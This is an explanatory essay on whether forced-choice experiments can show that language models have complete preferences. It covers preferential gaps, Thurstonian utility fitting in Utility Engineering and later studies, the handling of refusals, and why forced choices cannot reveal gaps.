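# Do forced-choice tests show that language models have complete preferences?

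## Complete preferences, indifference and preferential gaps

An agent has complete preferences if, for every two options, it prefers one to the other or is exactly indifferent between them. Researchers have recently applied this idea from economics and decision theory to large language models. They usually test for it with forced-choice questions, which describe two options and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put such questions to 23 models, found that larger models answered more decisively, and interpreted this as a form of emerging completeness. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that a forced binary choice collapses strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome, so a model with no preference still gives an answer that looks like a preference.

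An agent with complete preferences can rank two options as exactly tied, but it can't leave them unranked. Much of the disagreement depends on this distinction. The two states look alike from outside because the agent has no reason to answer "A" rather than "B" in either.

### Weak preference and what follows from it

Decision theorists define strict preference, indifference and preferential gaps in terms of one relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when it holds x to be at least as good as y. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ∼ y. If neither holds, the agent has not ranked the pair, which is called a preferential gap.

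Completeness requires at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x to hold for every pair of options. Indifference satisfies this because both hold. An agent that was indifferent between all options would therefore have complete preferences, but a single unranked pair is enough to make an agent's preferences incomplete. The literature on language models uses the same definition. Mazeika and colleagues allow only x ≻ y, y ≻ x and x ∼ y, as do Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Mazeika and colleagues also mention preferential gaps by name, and describe them as missing edges in a graph whose arrows stand for strict preferences. That description is slightly misleading, because indifference leaves no arrow in such a graph either.

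An agent's preferences can be complete without being transitive, or transitive without being complete. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z, so a preference cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) violates it. For example, on a board of three directors, Ann ranks three proposals x, y, z; Ben ranks them y, z, x; and Cara ranks them z, x, y. If the board goes by majority, it puts x over y, y over z and z over x, each by two votes to one, so its ranking is complete but cyclic. If the board instead ranks one proposal over another only when all three directors agree, no cycle can arise, but its ranking is incomplete because it has no view on any of the three pairs. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, use majority voting and unanimity to draw the same contrast. A low rate of cycles in a model's answers is therefore evidence about transitivity, but does not show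 whether the model has preferential gaps.

When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. It assigns each option a number, giving higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to options the agent is indifferent between. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order represents the same preferences.

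### Two careers

Gaps are easier to recognise in a case from ordinary life. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, offers the choice between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. (Thornley is a philosopher who proposes to build gaps into AI agents on purpose, as a way of getting useful agents that leave their shutdown button alone.)

Suppose accountancy pays $60,000 a year and clowning $40,000, and a woman who has thought about both prefers neither job to the other. If the accountancy firm then offers $500 more, she prefers the new offer to the original one, but she still does not prefer it to clowning. If the circus raises its offer by $500 instead, she still does not prefer clowning to accountancy.

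She cannot be indifferent between the original accountancy job (A) and the other job (B). She strictly prefers accountancy with the raise (A+) to A, so if she were indifferent between A and B, by transitivity she would also prefer A+ to B. She does not. Since she does not prefer A or B to the other either, she has not ranked them. By contrast, someone indifferent between two $20 notes would prefer either one if a single cent were added to it.

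A large enough improvement can still settle the choice. She would presumably become an accountant for a salary of $200,000. Her preferences still have a gap, because the definition requires only that some clear improvement fail to settle the choice.

We cannot explain her choices by supposing that $500 is too small for her to notice. In the standard model of such insensitivity, which Nishimura and Ok set out, an agent has a single utility function but cannot tell apart options whose utilities differ by no more than a fixed threshold. She notices the $500 when the job stays the same, so the raise exceeds the threshold. If she still cannot tell A+ from clowning, then clowning must have a higher utility than A. If she also cannot tell clowning with the raise from A, then A must have a higher utility than clowning. These cannot both be true. The argument needs both raises, which is a reason to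 improve each option in turn when testing for gaps.

### Several utility functions

No single utility function can represent her preferences. If it assigned the two options different numbers, she would prefer one of them, and if it assigned them the same number, adding $500 to either would make her prefer that one. A set of utility functions can represent her preferences under a unanimity rule. She weakly prefers x to y exactly when every function in the set assigns x at least as high a number as y, and her preference is strict when at least one function also assigns x a higher number.

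Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences over careers. Both measure salary in thousands of dollars, but the pleasure of clowning is worth $10,000 a year under u₁ and $30,000 a year under u₂.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant at $60,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Accountant at $60,500 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Clown at $40,000 | 50 | 70 |
| Clown at $40,500 | 50.5 | 70.5 |

Accountancy scores higher on u₁, by 60 to 50, and clowning scores higher on u₂, by 70 to 60. Because the two functions disagree, she prefers neither job, and a $500 change to either salary wouldn't alter either ordering. When only the pay differs, both functions rank the higher salary first, so she prefers $60,500 to $60,000 for the same work. If clowning pays $40,000, she prefers it when accountancy pays $50,000 or less, prefers accountancy when it pays $70,000 or more, and has a preferential gap when accountancy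 pays anything in between.

The average of the two functions gives accountancy and clowning exactly 60 each, so it predicts that an extra $500 for either career would make her prefer it. That prediction is wrong. Anyone who summarises such an agent with one fitted utility function likewise risks mistaking a preferential gap for indifference.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, began this line of work. The economists' standard theory of choice under risk, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Aumann rebuilt the theory without that assumption. In his version, if the agent prefers x to y, then the utility u(x) is greater than u(y), but a greater utility no longer implies a preference. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as first stated,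 though it held if a finite number of linear functions defined the preference order, or under a stronger version of one of the assumptions.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) credit Aumann with the unanimity rule and list later papers that extended and clarified it. One of these, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, proved that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over lotteries if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that, in more abstract spaces, a natural continuity condition guarantees such a representation when the space has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

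The lack of unanimity can also be among an agent's beliefs. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, which Nielsen and Rigotti discuss alongside Aumann's, the agent has one utility function and several probability distributions. It ranks two options only when all the distributions give the same ordering. Someone comparing two insurance policies may be unable to rank them because she is unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or because she is unsure how much she minds risk.

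### Why theorists doubt that rationality requires completeness

In a passage that Nielsen and Rigotti quote, von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that it may be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither state a preference between two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. Aumann also questioned completeness as a norm, asking, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that completeness is not required, because rationality constrains the judgements an agent actually makes but does not oblige it to make one about every pair. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps could be filled without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement. The would-be clown meets this weaker requirement, because any weighted average of her two utility functions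 that gives both some weight would fill her gaps in this way.

Preferential gaps might just be unfinished thinking, which a capable agent would continue until it found out which option it valued more. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment with human subjects bears on part of this explanation. Participants compared small gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it was not. They could answer that they did not know which gamble they preferred, and they could separately report indifference. In the main sample, 39% gave the "do not know" answer at least once, though only in about 3% of comparisons. Missing information seems to explain little of this, because the share of people who gave that answer was the same when the experimenters told them the exact probabilities. These people appear to have lacked a settled attitude to risk, which no further fact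 about the dictionary would have supplied. The experiment does not rule out that longer reflection would have supplied one, and people comparing gambles for a few dollars are weak evidence of how other kinds of agent would behave.

### What it means for a language model to choose

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After a forced-choice question, the relevant tokens are "A" and "B". The software then draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get "A" on one run and "B" on the next. The model's choice frequency for an option is the share of repeated trials in which it picks that option over the other.

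For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Ten draws give only a rough estimate of those probabilities. A model equally likely to choose either option would produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider about a third of the time.

If the model reasons in writing before it answers, as in one version of the prompt in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the software also draws the tokens of that reasoning at random, so different runs can contain different arguments and end on different letters. The choice frequency then summarises the results of many chains of reasoning.

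What a choice frequency shows about preference depends on how preference is defined. *The Shutdown Problem* defines it through behaviour: an agent prefers x to y if and only if it would reliably choose x over y. By that standard, a model that picks accountancy over clowning in 55% of trials has no preference between them, and if the figure barely moves when either salary rises by $500, the model has a preferential gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists instead understand a preference as a kind of judgement, which explains choices and is distinct from a disposition to choose. On this view, even a frequency of 100% is only evidence of a preference. Nishimura and Ok build the distinction into their formal model, which gives each agent a "core" relation for the rankings it is sure of and a "revealed" relation for what it picks from each pair. The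 core relation may have gaps, but they assume the revealed relation is complete because an observer who offers the agent a pair will see it pick something.

Frequencies near one half are the hardest to interpret. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may answer as if chance picked one of several orderings to produce each answer. In their tests on seven open-weight models, such a mixture often predicted the choices better than a single ordering did. This resembles the unanimity rule, but a mixture specifies how often each option wins, while the rule specifies only which preferences the agent has. Where the agent's utility functions disagree, the answer depends on a tie-break, which might be a coin flip or a fixed habit of picking whichever option comes first.

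## How forced choices are turned into a utility function

A choice frequency describes one pair of options. To combine thousands of these frequencies into a single utility function, Mazeika and colleagues ask a language model about a sample of pairs, fit a statistical model to its answers, and check how well the fitted utilities predict answers left out of the fit. Several later studies reuse this procedure with small changes, some of which affect what the results can show about completeness.

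### Collecting the answers

The options are 500 one-line descriptions of events, which the paper calls outcomes. Some concern whoever "you" refers to, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are news about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The value of an outcome can depend on what the model already believes. In Mazeika and colleagues' example, a model that thinks cancer is already cured might assign little utility to news of a cure.

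They put the questions to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, all released by the end of 2024, though an appendix lists 33 models as the set used in most of the experiments. They label the two outcomes Option A and Option B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and tell the model to respond with only "A" or "B". They ask about each pair ten times in each order, because some models choose one letter more often whichever outcome it stands for. They calculate the choice frequency from all 20 answers.

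Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking 20 questions about each pair would take about 2.5 million questions per model. By default, Mazeika and colleagues sample 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes, that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total.

They choose these pairs adaptively:

1. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, query them, and fit provisional utilities.
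2. Among the pairs they have not yet queried, they look for those whose provisional utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far.
3. They query a batch of these pairs, refit the utilities, and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, they loosen the criteria, and if necessary they fill up the batch with random pairs.

According to Mazeika and colleagues, this gives more accurate utilities than random sampling for the same number of questions. Tournament organisers pair players with similar scores for much the same reason, since a match between the best player and the worst adds little information about the ranking. The sample also contains more close calls than a random one would, so a model's answers should look somewhat less decisive in it than they would over all pairs.

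The appendix describes an optional last step. Researchers fill in some of the remaining pairs with the fitted model's predictions, using only those with high enough confidence, and then refit the model. These "pseudolabels" are not evidence about the language model's preferences, because the language model never gave those answers.

The procedure cannot record a preferential gap as a missing edge in the graph of preferences. Any mixture of "A" and "B" answers about a sampled pair gives a choice frequency, which the fit uses like any other. More than nine-tenths of the possible edges are missing, but only because nobody asked about those pairs.

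### The Thurstonian model

A language model's answers vary between trials and sometimes contradict each other, so an ordinary utility function would rarely fit them exactly. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model instead, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. It gives each outcome x a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of utilities with mean μx and variance σx². Each time the question comes up, the agent behaves as if it drew a utility for each of the two outcomes, independently of each other, and picked the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is then

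P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P(x over y) is the predicted choice frequency for x.
- μx and μy are the average utilities of the two outcomes.
- σx² and σy² measure how much each utility varies from one draw to the next.
- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

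The formula holds because the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The agent picks x whenever this difference is positive.

The means determine which outcome should win more often, and the variances affect how often it wins. If μx exceeds μy by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the predicted frequency of x winning is Φ(1), or 84%. If the variance of x rises to 3.5, the square root of the summed variances becomes 2 and the prediction falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

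Some researchers give every outcome the same variance, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, sets every σ to 1, which reduces the formula to Φ((μx − μy)/√2).

Unlike in an ordinary utility function, the distances between the numbers in a Thurstonian fit matter, because they predict how reliably one outcome is chosen over another. They do not necessarily measure how much better that outcome is. A model might pick $11 over $10 in every trial, which would put the two sums far apart on the fitted scale even though they differ by only a dollar. Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that real-valued utilities represent some moral views awkwardly. An absolute prohibition, for example, would require an infinite value.

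### Fitting three outcomes by hand

Suppose a model compares three outcomes from the list: receiving a kayak, a horse or $10. In 20 trials per pair (the numbers are invented), it picks the kayak over the horse 14 times, the horse over the $10 16 times, and the kayak over the $10 18 times. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the square root in the formula equals 1, so each frequency converts directly into a difference between two means.

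Since Φ(0.524) = 0.70, the kayak should be 0.524 above the horse. Since Φ(0.842) = 0.80, the horse should be 0.842 above the $10. The kayak should then be 1.366 above the $10 and be chosen over it 91% of the time. It was actually chosen 90% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.282. No set of means matches all three frequencies exactly, so we use least squares, which spreads the discrepancy of 0.084 evenly over the three differences. If we set the mean for the $10 at 0, the horse's mean is 0.814 and the kayak's is 1.310.

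| Pair | Observed frequency | Fitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 70% | 69% |
| Horse over $10 | 80% | 79% |
| Kayak over $10 | 90% | 90% |

The full procedure does the same with 500 means and 500 variances. A computer adjusts them until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible.

A preference cycle makes the fit much worse. Suppose the model had instead picked the $10 over the kayak in 14 of 20 trials. The same method now puts all three means within about 0.21 of each other and predicts frequencies between 42% and 58%, although one outcome won at least 70% of the trials in every pair. It also predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. Different variances would not help, because the formula can never predict that the outcome with the highest mean loses to another outcome more often than it wins, and in a cycle every outcome loses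 to one of the others.

A preferential gap is harder to see. Suppose a model answers like the woman choosing between accountancy and clowning, and flips a coin whenever she would have no preference. It picks accountancy with the $500 raise over the original accountancy job in 19 of 20 trials, but splits 10 to 10 between clowning and each accountancy job. With equal variances, the best fit puts clowning halfway between the two accountancy jobs. The fit therefore assigns the model mild preferences in two pairs where it has none, predicting that the job with the raise beats clowning 71% of the time and that clowning beats the original job equally often.

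Mazeika and colleagues let each option have its own variance, which can make the fit almost perfect. Suppose clowning has a variance of 99.5 and the accountancy jobs keep a variance of 0.5. The predicted frequencies are then 95% for the improved offer over the original, 53% for the improved offer over clowning, and 53% for clowning over the original offer. Twenty trials would be too few to distinguish these from the true frequencies. In the fitted model, the even splits result from a very noisy utility for clowning.

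A longer series of raises could reveal the mistake. Under the formula, each further raise should shift the split a little towards accountancy, whereas the model with a gap would keep splitting evenly until the salary was high enough for it to prefer accountancy. A list of 500 miscellaneous outcomes is unlikely to contain many such series. Whatever the model answers, the fitted means always rank two outcomes or make them exactly equal. The fitted utilities are therefore complete by construction, even for pairs that nobody asked about.

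### Three measures of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues report average confidence, the probability of a preference cycle, and the accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out choices. They offer only average confidence as a measure of completeness.

Average confidence is the choice frequency of whichever outcome won more often in each pair, averaged over all the pairs in the graph. A split of 90 to 10 in either direction counts as 90%, and an even split counts as 50%, the lowest possible value. The model's decisiveness is its average confidence minus 50 percentage points.

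Even a model that answered at random would have an average confidence above 50%, because 20 coin flips usually don't split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues simulated such a model and got 58.7%, almost exactly what probability theory predicts for 20 flips. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%.

They call average confidence only "one proxy" for completeness and concede that decisive answers might be "merely random arrangements". They also describe the proxy as measuring whether a model becomes "less indifferent", but a model can be indifferent between two options and still have complete preferences.

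They randomly sample sets of three outcomes from the graph and compute the probability that the choices among them form a preference cycle. If a coin flip settled each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible patterns would be cycles, so the chance of a cycle would be 25%. They report that this probability falls below 1% for the largest models.

They also give logarithms of this probability, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the random baseline. If these are base-10 logarithms, the probabilities are about 2.5% and 33%. Coin flips should produce less than 33%, so the contrast between the two figures is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

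The paper fits the utilities to some of the pairs and uses them to predict the winner in others. Held-out accuracy, which the paper calls utility model accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which the outcome with the higher fitted mean is also the one that the language model picked more often. The random baseline scored 50.3% and GPT-4o scored 92.0%.

The following table shows roughly what three idealised ways of answering would score with 20 trials per pair.

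| Way of answering | Average confidence | Probability of a cycle | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows one strict ranking | 100% | 0% | Near 100% |
| Gives each pair a fixed but arbitrary answer | 100% | 25% | About 50% |
| Flips a coin in every trial | 59% | 25% | About 50% |

Average confidence cannot rule out "random arrangements", meaning answers that are fixed but arbitrary. The other two measures rule them out for GPT-4o, whose answers clearly follow some common order for most pairs.

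Held-out accuracy is less informative about the remaining pairs because it only measures whether the predicted winner won. A predicted frequency of 95% and an observed frequency of 55% count as agreement. A model that followed a single ranking on 84% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 16% would also score about 92%. GPT-4o's result is therefore consistent with a sizeable minority of pairs that it ranks equally or does not rank at all. As Mazeika and colleagues argue, a good fit can distinguish an underlying utility function from entirely random data, but it is much less able to rule out randomness in only some pairs.

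### Checks on wording and settings

To find out whether the results depend on the form of the question, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini under several variations:

- They asked the questions in seven languages.
- They changed the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and introduced typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for instance by asking which option the model would select.
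- They replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They placed the question after long extracts from software-engineering tasks.

For each variation, the reported correlation between the new fitted means and the original ones was high. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference to the means, with correlations above 0.99. The number of trials per question mattered somewhat more.

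These checks are good evidence that the overall order of the outcomes does not depend on one particular prompt. They are weaker evidence about close pairs. The list runs from an asteroid impact to receiving $500,000, so two sets of utilities that match at the extremes will correlate strongly even if they differ on the kayak and the horse. The correlations also compare only the means, so they would not detect a change in the variances, which is where the preferential gap was hidden in the career example.

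Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple predictor, to estimate the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's internal activations as it reads the outcome's description. For the larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as the ordinary fit. This suggests that the fitted order reflects something the model computes when it reads an outcome. But the researchers trained the probe on the same forced choices with the same formula, so it also assigns every outcome a single mean and variance and cannot represent a gap in the preferences.

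### How later studies reuse the method

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to GPT-5.1. Experts helped draw up 48 principles for the use of AI in teaching, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one following the principle, one neutral and one contradicting it. With only 144 scenarios, Autenrieth could ask about all 10,296 pairs instead of a sample, and did so five times in each order. The answers were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79% of the observed preferences.

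Both figures are high, probably partly because of the choice of scenarios. Many pairs compare good teaching with bad, and a model that can tell the difference will answer these decisively and without cycles. Autenrieth describes the accuracy test without mentioning any held-out pairs, so the 92.79% may measure agreement with the same answers used to fit the utility function.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses 500 items and 12,500 comparisons, selected in five rounds with five partners per item. It reads the probabilities of the answer tokens directly from the model's output, which removes the sampling error that comes from asking only 10 or 20 times. It draws its sets of three from items next to each other in the fitted ranking, where cycles are most likely, so the test is more demanding than drawing three outcomes at random. It also refits the utilities on 1,000 resampled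 sets of items to estimate how uncertain its statistics are.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven more recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted each model separately in four domains, which gave 28 fits. Three of the domains concern saving lives, and their options combine a number with a religion, a nationality or an animal species, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The fourth consists of 136 political proposals. Before fitting, they set aside 5% of the pairs in each domain (between 459 and 701 pairs) as a test set.

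| Domain | Mean held-out accuracy over seven models |
|---|---|
| Religions | 0.986 |
| Animals | 0.937 |
| Countries | 0.934 |
| Political policies | 0.921 |
| All four | 0.944 |

The individual accuracies on choices that the fits had not used ranged from 0.889 to 1.000, so the method still works on models released well after the original study. However, a model can answer many of the questions about saving lives just by picking the larger number. Average accuracy was lowest for political policies, the only domain without numbers of lives to compare.

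Zhou and Ackerman also found that fitted utility almost always rises with the number of lives saved when the religion, nationality or species stays the same. The average rank correlation was 0.9998. In the career example, this is like ranking a job with a $500 raise above the same job without it. This result does not show whether saving one more panda would change a choice between pandas and giraffes.

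Zhou and Ackerman collected these answers at a temperature of 0, at which the software always takes the most probable answer. They describe this as matching the original protocol, although Mazeika and colleagues mostly used 1.0. A model that gives x a 55% probability in both listing orders chooses x about 55% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, but every time at 0. A very slight leaning can therefore look like a firm preference at a temperature of 0, and average confidence is not comparable between the two settings.

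### Refusals and other unusable answers

Instead of answering "A" or "B", models may refuse, say that the options are equal, or reply in a form that the researchers' software cannot interpret. The February 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* states no rule for such answers. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues mention normalising the 20 samples into a distribution over the two outcomes, which would be consistent with leaving out unusable answers. Zhou and Ackerman count each such answer as half a vote for each option.

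Different rules can give considerably different results. The table below shows the results of three rules for a model that picks x in 8 of 20 trials and refuses in the other 12, and for a model that always refuses.

| Rule | 8 answers for x, 12 refusals | 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Count each refusal as half a vote for each option | 70% for x | 50% for x |
| Leave refusals out | 100% for x | No frequency |
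| Report refusals separately | 40% for x, 60% refusals | 100% refusals |

Under the half-vote rule, a model that always refuses to compare two options gets the same score as one that picks each of them half the time. The Thurstonian fit then moves the two means closer together, as it would for a model that was exactly indifferent. But an indifferent model would choose an option once it became clearly better, and a model that refuses might not. Suppose it declines to choose between saving 10 people from Kenya and 10 from Norway, and still declines when the number from Kenya rises to 11. This might indicate a preferential gap, or the model might have been trained to avoid such questions whatever it prefers. In either case, the half-vote rule records both refusals as even splits.

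Leaving refusals out makes a model look more decisive, since a few answers in one direction can then count as unanimity. Reading token probabilities can cause the same problem. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 8% and "B" 2%, while the other 90% goes to words that would begin a refusal. If researchers rescale the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to 100%, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* appears to do, the model seems to favour "A" by 80% to 20%.

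The effect of the half-vote rule on Zhou and Ackerman's fits depends on how often the models refused. Refusals were probably uncommon, because a mean accuracy of 0.944 would be hard to reach with many evenly split pairs, unless the accuracy calculation skipped those pairs.

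## Why a forced choice cannot by itself show completeness

Fitted utilities cannot reveal a preferential gap. The raw answers cannot either, because forced choices give a complete relation before anyone fits a model to them.

### A short proof

Let p(x, y) be the share of trials in which a model chooses x over y. Every answer counts for one option or the other, so p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1. Suppose we infer that the model weakly prefers x to y (x ≽ y) whenever p(x, y) is at least one half.

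1. If completeness failed for some pair, neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x would hold.
2. Both frequencies would then be below one half.
3. Their sum would be below 1, which is impossible.

At least one direction therefore holds for every pair tested, and the proof assumes nothing about the model, so even a coin would pass. If heads counts as choosing x and the coin is flipped 20 times per pair, the results will count as a strict preference in about 82% of pairs and as indifference in the rest, where the flips split 10 to 10.

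A forced-choice test ranks every pair by design, so the absence of unranked pairs is not a finding about the model. The design does not guarantee transitivity, since the majority choices in three pairs can form a cycle. A low rate of cycles is therefore a finding about the model.

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, makes the same point about people. Someone who is undecided between x and y but has to choose one will make a choice that a person with complete preferences could also have made. Danan therefore ran a two-session experiment in which participants could either commit at once to a sure gain or a simple lottery, or postpone the choice. A small bonus for committing early screened out people who waited only because they were indifferent about when to choose. The results showed significant violations of completeness, if we accept Danan's assumption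 that people strictly prefer to postpone a choice exactly when they are undecided.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report a "completeness index", which is the probability that a model's answer is one of the permitted labels. In choices between investment portfolios, ten of twelve models scored above 0.96, and the lowest score was 0.758, for Llama 3.1 70B. A model can fail this index, but the index does not measure whether its preferences are complete. A model that ranks every pair of portfolios loses points if it starts its answer with a formatting symbol, and one with many gaps in its preferences gets a perfect score if it always answers "A" or "B".

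### Four agents

An example with four agents choosing between flats shows what forced choices do not settle. Each flat has a score out of 10 for location and another for space.

| Flat | Location | Space | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Orchard | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Market | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Park | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Harbour is better than Market on both scales, and Orchard is better than Park on both. In the other four pairs, one flat has the better location and the other has more space.

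- **Agent (a)** has complete preferences with noise. It values each flat at the sum of the scores, but the value varies from trial to trial with a variance of 2.
- **Agent (b)** has preferential gaps and settles them by flipping a coin. It prefers one flat to another only if that flat is at least as good on both scales and better on one.
- **Agent (c)** has the same preferences as agent (b), including the gaps, but settles them by a fixed rule. It adds the two scores and takes the flat with the higher sum.
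- **Agent (d)** has no preferences between the flats and always picks whichever one comes first in the question.

If we ask about every pair many times, half the time in each order, the agents choose the first-named flat with these frequencies:

| Pair | (a) Noisy ranking | (b) Coin flip | (c) Fixed rule | (d) Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour over Market | 84% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Orchard over Park | 93% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
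| Harbour over Orchard | 69% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Harbour over Park | 98% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Orchard over Market | 69% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Market over Park | 84% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 83% | 67% | 100% | 50% |

Agent (b) is the easiest to detect. In every set of three flats, it decides two of the three pairs by coin flip. Ignoring exact ties, its majority choices form a cycle in a quarter of these sets, the same rate that random answers to all three pairs would produce.

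Agent (d) splits evenly only because we swapped the order. If we had always listed the flats alphabetically, it would have picked Harbour over everything, Market over Orchard and Park, and Orchard over Park, and so looked decisive and free of cycles. Even with the orders swapped, we cannot tell from its answers whether it is exactly indifferent between all the flats, which would make its preferences complete, or has not ranked any of them.

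### How a fixed rule hides the gaps

Agent (c) chooses the flat with the higher sum in every pair. If it prefers one flat, that flat is at least as good on both scales and better on one, so its sum is higher. If it has a gap between the two, it follows the rule and chooses the flat with the higher sum.

Suppose a fifth agent has complete preferences, values each flat by the sum of its scores and makes no errors. It would give the same answer as agent (c) every time, so no statistic computed from the answers could distinguish them. Both agents are fully decisive and never produce a cycle, and the same utility function predicts all their answers, including any not used to fit it. Noise would not help either, because if agent (c) misread each score by a normally distributed amount with a variance of 1, its choice frequencies would exactly match those of agent (a).

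The example extends beyond agents that add scores to any agent with transitive preferences over a finite set of options, however many gaps those preferences have. There is always at least one option to which the agent prefers no other. That option can go at the top of a list, and the same step can be repeated with the options that remain. The finished list contradicts none of the agent's preferences, and it orders every pair the agent leaves unranked. If the agent uses the list to break ties, it answers every forced choice as an agent with complete preferences would. No number of forced choices between pairs can therefore rule out gaps.

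Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a related result about the statistical models that researchers fit to human choices. They suppose that a person has several priorities, each with a weight, and adds up the evidence for each option separately. If there is little evidence for either option, the person is indifferent. If there is strong evidence for both and it nearly balances, the person is in conflict, which resembles a preferential gap. The Thurstonian model with equal variances turns out to be a special case of theirs, in which the thresholds for indifference and conflict are both zero, so neither state can occur. (The result also requires that each priority can judge one case without regard to what happens in others.)

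This special case ignores whether a choice involves a trade-off. Harbour is 6 points better than Orchard for location but 5 points worse for space, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. There is no trade-off between Harbour and a flat that scores 7 for location and 3 for space, since Harbour is 1 point better for location and equal on space. Harbour's total score is 1 point higher in both cases, so the model for agent (a) predicts that the agent chooses Harbour 69% of the time in both.

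People seem to experience such conflicts. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 participants each talked through three choices about which patient should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. In simulations, Flanigan and Si also found that a learner that assumes the wrong way of settling conflicts can misjudge a person's priorities, badly on some measures and modestly on others.

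The closest evidence on language models concerns how they judge a person's preferences, not what they prefer themselves. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person prefers. Suppose someone ranks apples first, then pears, plums and figs. If a model is asked whether she would rather have an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum, it should answer that the ranking does not settle the question.

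All four models instead chose the bundle with the best single item in almost every such case, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. A utility function fits this rule perfectly if it assigns each item more value than all the lower-ranked items combined. The experiment shows that current models can apply a fixed rule without comment when a ranking does not settle a choice. It does not show that they settle gaps in their own preferences this way, or that they have such gaps.

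### Decisiveness as a measure of completeness

Agent (c) has higher average confidence than agent (a), although agent (a) has complete preferences and agent (c) does not. An agent can have any level of decisiveness, whether or not its preferences are complete. The table gives an example of each extreme.

| | Complete preferences | Incomplete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero decisiveness | Exactly indifferent between all options, and flips a coin | Has not ranked any pair, and flips a coin |
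| Maximum decisiveness | Has a strict ranking and follows it without error | Has gaps, and settles them by a fixed rule |

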